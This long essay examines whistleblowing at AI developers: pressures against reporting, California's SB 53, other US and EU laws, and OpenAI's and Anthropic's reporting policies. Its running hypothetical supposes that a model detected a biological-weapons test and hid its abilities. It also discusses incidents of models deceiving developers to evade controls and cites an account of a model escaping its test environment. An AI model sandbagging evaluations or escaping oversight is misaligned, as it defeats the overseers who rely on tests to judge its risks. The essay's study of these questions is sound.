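People at these companies disagree just as much about the biggest decisions. Mills, a reporter for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. She reports that many employees there no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

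OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. It said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Mills's sources are anonymous and include people outside the companies, so readers cannot turn "many employees" into a percentage. Her story is good evidence that well-informed staff disagree about whether a release would be reckless, but weaker evidence that the disagreement keeps anyone quiet, since the people she describes were arguing about the question at work.

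### Small teams and traceable reports

The details in an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 40 can open the results of the biological-weapons test. Eight people attended the launch review, and only one of them, an engineer, objected. If the engineer mentions in a complaint that the result came from last month's model, a vice-president will know whom to suspect. The engineer could leave out that detail, but then an investigator would not know which model to check.

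Developers have good reasons to limit access to such material, which could help an attacker or a competitor. But each limit also leaves fewer people who could have written a report, which makes the reporter easier to identify. If Anthropic records all its critical AI development work, as it plans to, the records will help investigators confirm a complaint but could also show who opened the relevant file the day before the complaint arrived. A company that wants staff to trust its hotline would have to forbid using the logs to identify reporters, and convince staff that it had done so.

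Even learning how to report may attract attention. A former insider told the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, that managers would automatically find out if an employee took part in training on the company's whistleblowing procedures. This is one person's account of one unnamed employer.

AIWI has faced the same problem in its own work. It is running an anonymous survey of AI company staff with Coventry University and has to keep out impostors without identifying anyone. On its recruitment page, AIWI promises that it collects no metadata, but further down it says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation, but the apparent contradiction might deter staff who are worried about being identified.

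There are strong reasons to think this pressure discourages reporting, but there is little direct evidence of how much it affects AI staff. The signatories' request for verifiable anonymity suggests that at least some insiders do not think a promise of confidentiality is enough.

### Loyalty to the mission, the team and the race

Robinson is an unusually well-placed critic of OpenAI's culture. He spent three and a half years at the company and led transparency work on its safety team. According to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), he also oversaw the safety reports for 12 advanced model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework.

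He announced his resignation in the *Atlantic* essay, which argues that AI developers should operate more like nuclear plants, with careful planning and several layers of protection against human error. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thinks the work needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He blamed the recent failures on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*).

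OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson complained about haste, and the published quotations do not describe anyone who was afraid to speak. But haste can also keep people quiet. Someone who sees friends working late to finish a launch may be reluctant to give them more work, and people soon stop noticing shortcuts that everyone takes. Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years, so most of his colleagues had even less experience of how the company used to do things or had treated earlier complaints.

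Competition gives staff another reason not to report concerns. An engineer who believes that a less careful company will take the lead whenever hers pauses may think that delaying the launch would make the world less safe, and so feel that staying silent is responsible. Kokotajlo may have had this reasoning in mind when he wrote that he was concerned people were "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions".

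By autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly backing a slower pace for the industry, which should make it easier for their staff to say that development is too fast. But an executive who sincerely wants every company to slow down together can still be annoyed with an engineer who delays a launch at the executive's own company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a New York legislator's complaint that tech companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

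Safety staff may also keep quiet to protect their teams. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic people to build safeguards, but executives gradually lost interest and cut the teams' funding. When some of the staff spoke out, the companies reorganised. OpenAI broke up its team on long-term AI risks in May 2024, a year after announcing it. A safety researcher who remembers this might save her objections for the most serious cases, so that her team keeps its budget and its seat at launch meetings.

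The evidence that loyalty discourages reporting is weaker than the evidence for the other pressures. No one has measured how strongly AI staff feel loyalty or whether it affects what they report. Loyalty can also lead people to speak out. Robinson and Kokotajlo both seem to have gone public because they took the aim of safe AI seriously.

### Not knowing or trusting the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies, including contractors. In *AI Companies*, its public appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, AIWI reports that a large share of the interviewees did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap.

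One insider in AIWI's anonymous survey admitted to being poorly informed about the procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. This second worry is plausible because a manager can punish someone without leaving evidence by giving her dull projects or no longer inviting her to meetings.

AIWI does not state how many people it interviewed or how it found them, so "a large share" could mean six people out of ten or sixty out of a hundred. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more worried than their colleagues, and AIWI is using the interviews to argue for a policy it already favours. The quotations show that some people inside AI companies hold these views, but not how common the views are.

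The survey with Coventry University could tell us more. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks which concerns they could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they would use. AIWI has promised a report but appears not to have published any results as of early December 2026, so there are no figures yet to compare with those from police surveys.

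The survey's results, when they appear, will come from people who chose to take part. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. The survey may show which barriers respondents mention most, but it won't show whether staff at one developer trust their hotline more than staff at another. Developers could find this out by surveying all their employees and publishing the answers.

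### Open disagreement inside the companies

There is also good evidence that AI staff often say what they think. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and several other executives answered employees' questions about the exit contract at a meeting during the 2024 dispute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed the company's cultural and ethical disagreements at length in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly, while still in the job, that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

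Reports of safety problems sometimes change decisions, too. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Someone had to record and pass on that result, and people with authority had to accept it.

These examples suggest that AI companies have no general rule of silence about safety. But most of them are arguments about company policy, not reports about peers. An engineer can tell a meeting that the company is moving too fast without getting a colleague into trouble. If she reports that her teammate copied a test result, she may damage his career and will still have to sit next to him. Many police officers reject the code of silence in principle but expect to be shunned if they break it. Employees at an AI company could likewise debate policy openly and still rarely report the shortcuts their colleagues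 take.

Mills's story is also mixed evidence of silence inside the companies. More than two dozen people discussed the companies' most sensitive models with a reporter, but they would not let her use their names. Some may have gone to her because they thought nobody inside would act. Others may have been describing debates that their managers had already heard.

The public evidence shows that one company put heavy financial pressure on departing staff, and it gives reasons to expect several kinds of hesitation among current staff. It doesn't establish that AI companies have a code of silence like the one the Mollen Commission found in New York. Nobody has yet run a scenario survey at an AI developer to measure how many engineers would report the copied test, or how many think their colleagues would.

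### Fewer people may see the problem

AI models now write most of the code at the leading developers, so fewer people may be in a position to notice unsafe work. This is an inference from how the work has changed, and nobody has shown that it is happening.

Suppose five engineers used to build a safeguard together, and each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw. At least one of them would notice it 83% of the time. Now one engineer directs a team of AI agents that does the same job. If she still has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw, no human will know about it 70% of the time.

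Diekmann's model gives some reason to expect that she will report a problem when she does notice it, because a lone witness cannot leave the report to someone else. But any report about the safeguard will obviously have come from her, and since she was directing the agents, she may have to report her own mistake.

Delegating work to AI agents could also make problems easier to catch and report. Agents leave detailed records of their work, and other models can check that work far more thoroughly than a busy colleague would. An engineer may also find it easier to report a careless AI agent than a careless friend, unless she expects to be blamed for the agent's mistakes.

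## What the law protects and requires

An engineer's legal protection against being fired for reporting a danger depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she tells. In most places, it also depends on whether the company has broken a law.

Suppose her team did rerun the biological-weapons test, and the new model passed. The company has now done everything it promised in its safety framework. She still believes the model recognised the test and hid what it can do, and that after release it could help a novice make a weapon. As far as she knows, nobody has broken any law. The table shows how five laws and one bill would apply to her if she gave a warning and lost her job over it.

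| Law | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Whom she can tell | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only for staff who handle risk, and only for catastrophic risks | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | Court order against retaliation, legal fees |
| California's general whistleblower law | No | – | – |
| New York's labour law | Yes | Supervisor, then usually a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages |
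| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | No, only securities violations | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, a bill) | Yes | Employer or government | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Not directly, but a dangerous model may breach the AI Act | Employer, national authority, EU AI Office | Compensation and interim relief under national law |

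Her position in California would be much better if the company had relied on last month's copied result to launch. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a developer that skips a test it promised there breaks the law. Any employee in the state can report such a breach under the general whistleblower law, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for developers' staff.

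### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) governs companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and deaths after a developer loses control of a model.

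An engineer who runs the biological-weapons test almost certainly qualifies under the definition, while a colleague who designs the chat window and hears secondhand that the test was too easy probably does not. Many people fall in between, such as a programmer who spends one day a week on safeguards, and the definition doesn't specify how much of a job must concern risk.

A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". That is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

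- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The engineer's fear fits the first item, and a biological weapon could plausibly injure more than 50 people. She does not have to be right, but she needs more than a hunch, such as test transcripts in which the model seems to detect that it is being tested. If she feared instead that the model would encourage suicidal users to harm themselves, SB 53 would not protect that warning, because it does not cover deaths that happen separately, whatever their total.

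The threshold could exclude a warning that later came true. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's model would break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face. To qualify under SB 53's danger test, she would have needed reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The public account of the attack describes no harm on that scale.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. It doesn't protect reports to a journalist, an outside evaluator or a teammate who can't investigate or correct the problem. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that the ban on silencing employees also covers contracts, so a developer can't get around it with a broad non-disclosure agreement.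 But a contract could still forbid an employee to talk to a newspaper, so SB 53 would not have outlawed everything in OpenAI's old exit agreement, even for covered employees.

### The internal process and the burden of proof

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done in response. This requires a way to reply to someone whose name the developer does not know, but the law leaves the design to each developer.

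At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A part-time board member who would otherwise depend on what executives choose to tell her should learn of the engineer's warning this way, though perhaps three months after the launch. The Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million covers failures such as breaking the published framework or not reporting an incident, but not running this process badly.

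The engineer can use the internal process if she believes in good faith that the danger exists, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore use the anonymous channel and still lack protection if the company works out who she is.

If she does have reasonable cause and the company dismisses her, the burden of proof favours her. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. An email in which the vice-president complains about the trouble she has caused might be enough. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A redundancy list that predates her report would help the company prove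 this, but a manager's recollection that she had always been difficult probably wouldn't.

A covered employee can also ask a judge to block her dismissal while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees out of using their rights. If the judge grants the order, an appeal does not suspend it. For someone a few weeks from her first vesting date, a quick order could help more than winning the case two years later. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

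### What the company must report

Under SB 53, the company must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not require the engineer to report anything.

The deadline runs from discovery, so it may not start while the only people who know about an incident keep quiet. This gives a careless company some reason not to investigate. It also means that an internal report can have legal consequences that a private conversation doesn't. Suppose the engineer proves to her superiors that the model deliberately failed the biological-weapons test to hide its abilities. The failure arguably counts as a critical safety incident, because the model used deception to defeat its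 developer's controls in a test not designed to provoke deception. Once the company knows, staying silent for more than 15 days could itself be a breach, which she could then report.

### Is the California law too narrow?

Legislators changed California's SB 53 considerably in its last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists amendments made to meet opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits. The bill was amended on September 5 and became law on September 29. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (*San Francisco Public Press*, 2025) reported critics' complaint that the late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

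Removing contractors from the law was probably the most damaging change for oversight. As the Assembly committee pointed out, the law now leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They see the tests firsthand and have fewer friends inside the company to protect. But they also have good reason to keep quiet, because they depend on the company for their next contract.

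"Illusion" goes too far, though, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place. An employee who is not a covered employee can still report a broken safety framework or a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk to a government agency or a superior. The narrow definition leaves such an employee unprotected in cases like the engineer's, which involve a danger that doesn't involve a breach of the law.

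Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wanted an even narrower law. They argued that California already had strong whistleblower rules, that separate rules for one industry would cause confusion, and that employees and companies needed a clear rule. They wrote that "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective test because people in research may disagree significantly about what counts as a risk. Existing law avoids this problem by covering only illegal acts.

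Their point about disagreement is serious. A manager who could face a lawsuit after every argument about whether a test is good enough might stop inviting people to argue. But protecting only reports of illegal conduct would exclude the engineer entirely, and most of what a developer does with a dangerous model is currently legal. Judges and juries also routinely decide whether someone's belief was reasonable. The groups were wrong to cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting people who report dangers to public health, because the Act's whistleblower section concerns fraud and breaches of securities rules.

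Some people have proposed protecting reports that a company broke its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to making a breach of company policy a condition of protection, because companies could then avoid trouble by adopting weaker policies. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by also protecting reports of catastrophic danger. But the Act does not prescribe how strict a company's framework must be, and for dangers short of catastrophic, a vague framework leaves employees with less to report than a detailed one.

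Bullock and Arnold also argued that the state needs a secure office or hotline for AI reports, with staff who know what to do with them. SB 53 instead lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing hotline for corporate wrongdoing. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees.

### New York and Illinois

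New York goes further than California for most workers. Since 2022, its Labor Law has protected current and former employees, and individual contractors, who report something they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They do not have to identify a broken law or expect 50 casualties. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and lost pay, and for punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

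According to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws mostly protect reports of illegality, and New York's is the exception. Illinois is another exception, because its law, as Bullock and Arnold cite it, protects people who believe in good faith that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. A chat-window designer in a developer's New York office could therefore warn her supervisor about the too-easy test with legal protection that her counterpart in San Francisco lacks.

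### Federal law and *Digital Realty*

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Congress has written separate rules for particular kinds of wrongdoing, and protection can depend on whom the employee told first. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers, but not the SEC, that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

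Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports at public companies, but the employee must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days and can recover less. Neither act protects the engineer unless her warning is also about securities, for example because the company told investors that its tests would catch a dangerous model when it knew they would not.

The ruling gives a well-advised employee a reason to go to the regulator before her manager. Many people go to their manager first, as half of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers did. A law that protects only external reports leaves them unprotected while the company could still fix the problem quietly.

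### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would fill much of this gap. It would protect both internal and external reports and stop employers from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. According to Sayidali and colleagues, its most important feature is that it covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law.

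Congress borrowed this test from the law for federal government employees. In one of the best-known cases under that law, Teresa Chambers, who led the United States Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe. The government dismissed her. A federal appeals court held that whether a danger is substantial and specific depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Chambers won reinstatement in 2011, more than six years after her dismissal.

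A warning that AI is advancing too fast would probably fail this test. The engineer's warning is stronger because she can name the model, the kind of harm and the date the public gets access. Its weak point is showing that the harm is likely, which depends on her evidence that the model hid its abilities.

AIWI warns that the bill could leave out evaluators whom developers hire to test their models, as well as employees who report breaches of state AI laws. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill as covering independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues present contractor coverage as an improvement in a later version. Because these accounts differ, contractors would be unwise to assume the bill covers them.

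Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons put forward that later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass, so the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In August the amendment had not yet received a vote, and the stand-alone bill was still pending. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

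Other federal proposals differ on whether they protect whistleblowers. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, includes protections. The FRONTIER Act, which would set up federal oversight of advanced models, had none as introduced in July 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules.

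By early December, Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of them has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three on testing, licensing and liability but does not discuss whistleblowers. It reports that none of them would override stronger state laws, so the protections in California, New York and Illinois would probably survive.

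Even groups that want strict AI regulation do not treat whistleblower rules as the top priority. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders with their minimum demands for an AI law. They asked for binding safety standards and independent evaluations, and listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention. But an inspector who visits before each launch would learn much less if the staff who ran the tests were afraid to talk.

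### The European Union

An engineer in a developer's Dublin office would be better protected than most of her American colleagues. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. According to Kodama and Chen, employees with contracts under EU law can enforce this protection from August 2026. The protection also covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, who need only reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true.

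The Directive covers breaches, not dangers as such, but she can report her concern as a breach of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. If she believes the test was too easy to reveal what the model can do, she can report that the company has failed to assess the risk properly. The Directive also covers reasonable suspicions and breaches that are very likely to happen, so she need not wait for the launch. If the company fires her, she must show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company has to prove that it had a justified reason.

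She can use her employer's internal channel, go to a national authority or write directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office's online reporting tool, which opened in November 2025, accepts reports and documents in any official EU language. She can stay anonymous and use a secure inbox to answer questions and follow the office's progress. For the tool's first nine months, users had confidentiality but could not yet rely on the Directive if their employer found out and dismissed them for reporting a breach of the AI Act.

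The Directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, unlike the American laws for private employees described above. She must normally have reported to an authority first and received no adequate response in time, but she can go straight to the press if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have made a broader promise by signing the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They commit not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, even if the company has broken no rule. Meta declined to sign. It is unclear whether an employee dismissed by a signatory could sue on a commitment made to regulators.

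### What law can change

Legal protection works best against a visible act by an employer, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a contract that forbids reporting. A court can stop these acts or order compensation, which reduces the risk of speaking up.

SB 53 may also influence who speaks up. It protects risk staff more than others, which makes reporting safer for them, and their colleagues may come to leave reporting to them, as happened in the Zurich experiments. This could be useful if risk staff see most of the problems, but it would be harmful if a designer or salesperson with important information assumed that the safety team already had it.

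Quiet exclusion is much harder to deal with. If the vice-president stops inviting the engineer to launch reviews, he can say that the meetings had become too large. The Directive forbids retaliation, including ostracism and poor performance reviews, and the Code of Practice mentions hostile work environments. But an employee still has to prove that the coldness exists and amounts to more than ordinary office friction. Even if she does, a court can order her employer to reinstate her but cannot make her colleagues socialize with her.

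A new law does not by itself change what employees expect of their colleagues, and those expectations seemed to matter more to police officers than knowing the rules. Employees might revise them after seeing a colleague report a problem and keep both her job and her friends, but the confidentiality that protects her also keeps others from learning that it went well. California's yearly count of reports could help a little by showing AI staff that others in the industry do come forward.

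## How reporting channels at AI companies work

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give their risk staff an anonymous way to report dangers, but each company designs its own channel. By June 2026, only two of the nine developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a full policy telling staff how to report a safety problem and what would happen next.

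OpenAI published its first reporting policy, a three-page document, in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit contracts. It replaced this with a 13-page version in January 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy only for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and revised it in February 2026.

### A report at OpenAI

Suppose the engineer works at OpenAI, and the vice-president relied on last month's biological-weapons test result to launch the model over the engineer's objection. The case does not describe a real event at either company.

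OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sorts reports into two categories. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional breaches of its AI safety policies. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework.

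The engineer's report could fall into either category. If the vice-president knew that the framework required a new test and skipped it anyway, he probably committed misconduct. If he honestly thought the old result was close enough, OpenAI may treat the report as a safety concern. The category therefore depends partly on what he was thinking, which she can only guess. It would help to mention that she warned him at the meeting, in front of seven colleagues.

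The engineer can report misconduct to her manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which accepts spoken or written anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews those involved and works out whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. If the accused is a vice-president, that manager may be the person who wanted the launch. The engineer should get an update within 30 days of reporting, barring special circumstances.

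For safety concerns, however, OpenAI wants staff to start in ordinary settings such as research discussions and launch meetings, because judging these concerns takes a lot of background knowledge. The engineer has already tried that and can now take her concern to Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance will review it with experts on the subject.

The review only checks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, Compliance can conclude that this is a business or policy decision in which the appropriate people took part. If not, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this process is not a formal investigation.

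There is a good case for handling safety concerns this way. Compliance staff cannot judge whether a biological-weapons test was hard enough, and colleagues may stop arguing openly if any argument can turn into an investigation. The engineer may also be more willing to speak up if her report does not make her teammate a suspect. If reviewers ask whether the board's committee knows about the old test result, they could give that part-time committee information it lacks.

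The process works less well when the reporter believes that the right people had all the facts and still made a reckless decision. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group knew that the test result was a month old, discussed it and recommended the launch anyway. Compliance could then correctly find that the right people had made the decision, and the engineer's concern would remain unresolved. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. That is sensible advice for most disputes, but a nervous employee could take it as a reason to drop a serious one.

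She may also wait longer for an answer, because the two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the misconduct procedure. For a safety concern, OpenAI commits to telling her when the review has ended but sets no deadline, so the public may have been using the model for months by then.

#### Anonymity and retaliation at OpenAI

OpenAI's Integrity Line has run around the clock since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance can use the line to ask an anonymous reporter questions, and the reporter can choose whether to answer. OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify anonymous reporters.

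The content of the report may still identify her, since only she objected at the launch review. Compliance also has to consult people who understand biological-weapons tests, and a company employs few of them, so some may have been at the review. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has procedures for shielding case details from the internal experts it consults. In the European Union, OpenAI also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity, or details that would identify her, without her explicit consent unless the law requires disclosure. Its main policy doesn't include this consent rule.

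OpenAI protects people who report something because they reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. They lose that protection only if they know their report is false or misleading. The ban on retaliation covers subtle acts, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management". A poor review six months after a report could be either, and the person who made the report would have trouble proving which.

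OpenAI may check on a reporter 30 to 45 days after closing an investigation into certain types of concern, such as harassment and discrimination, but it does not list AI safety among them. The check would also come too early to catch a missed promotion at the end of the year.

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to the company. Contractors should normally go to their own employer first, unless the problem involves an OpenAI employee or is an emergency. The general definition of who is covered excludes former employees, but the European appendix includes them. A researcher who realises only after leaving the San Francisco office that a test was flawed can therefore rely on the policy less than one who left the Dublin office.

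#### Going outside OpenAI

An engineer at OpenAI can report to a government body at any time without telling the company first. OpenAI's policy lists Congress, the SEC and the California Attorney General's hotline, among others. The company still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey whether they protect disclosures to outside parties such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI answered "full", but its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies. OpenAI's policy discusses disclosure to the press only in its European appendix, which warns that the law protects this in limited circumstances. For an employee, the policy's wording, preferably as interpreted by a lawyer, is a better guide than the survey answer.

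### A report at Anthropic

If the engineer works at Anthropic, she first has to decide whether the launch broke the RSP, because the published *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy* covers only RSP violations. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it also has a general whistleblowing policy for breaches of law, company policies and its standards, but it keeps that policy internal.

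Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives an employee reporting a concern fewer firm rules to cite than its name suggests. For example, Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmaps as public goals, not hard commitments, so missing one would not in itself be a breach. Many other decisions depend on the company's judgement of whether its risk assessment is good enough. Using an outdated test result in a Risk Report would probably be noncompliance, but using a recent result from a test that was too easy might not be.

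A more serious gap concerns Anthropic's other safety framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other laws. According to Anthropic, this framework covers cyberattacks, which have no threshold of their own in the RSP. A team that skipped a promised cyberattack test may therefore have breached California law without breaching the RSP. An employee who discovered this would presumably have to report it under the policy that outsiders cannot read.

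#### Who receives the report

At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default. Jared Kaplan held this post in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The officer understands the rules and has the power to act on a report quickly. He also approves launches based on the company's risk assessments and makes judgement calls about what the Responsible Scaling Policy means.

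The engineer's report may therefore go to the person who approved the launch. If he approved it because the slide misled him, he will probably want to know. But if he knew the result was old and thought the RSP allowed it, he would be interpreting the rule to judge his own decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a choice of recipients for reports, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Any report about the officer's own conduct must go to a board member. In the version of the reporting policy that AIWI read, those reports went to Anthropic's president. But an engineer may know only what a vice-president did, and would then have to guess whether the officer was involved before choosing a recipient.

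She can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, the hotline company whose records Stubben and Welch studied.

#### Informal questions

When Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, it added a way for staff to ask informally about possible breaches. If the engineer were unsure whether a safety lead had approved reusing the old result, she could use this channel to find out without accusing anyone.

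An informal conversation does not count as a report under Anthropic's policy, so it does not trigger the company's commitments for handling reports. Anthropic commits to investigate reports promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and keep a record of each report and its findings. It also gives the board quarterly updates on reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly.

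An informal conversation starts none of these steps. If five engineers on different teams each ask whether they may reuse old results, and each gets a reassuring answer, the board's quarterly update could still show no reports. An employee might also come away believing she had reported the problem. Anthropic could reduce both risks by having whoever she spoke to ask whether she wants to make a formal report, and by giving the board a count of informal questions on each subject.

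#### What happens afterwards

Anthropic's published commitments set no deadline for replying to people who report concerns. The Future of Life Institute gave the company zero out of ten on acknowledging reports within seven days and zero out of ten on giving feedback within three months. Covered employees in California who use the anonymous channel required by SB 53 are legally entitled to monthly updates.

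Someone who suffers retaliation is supposed to tell a manager or a People Partner, a member of the HR staff. This is a weak point because if her manager is the one retaliating, for example by no longer inviting her to meetings, the People Partner may be her only realistic choice and may work closely with the manager. At OpenAI, retaliation counts as misconduct, so she could report it to Compliance or through another misconduct channel. An independent recipient would help more than anonymity, which would be of little use in either case because the company cannot stop retaliation without knowing who is suffering it.

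Two other Anthropic commitments should help. The company will not use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public or from disclosing that such a clause exists. About once a year, it will also commission an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewers could examine how the company handled reports, though the policy does not specifically require them to.

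#### A concern that breaks no rule

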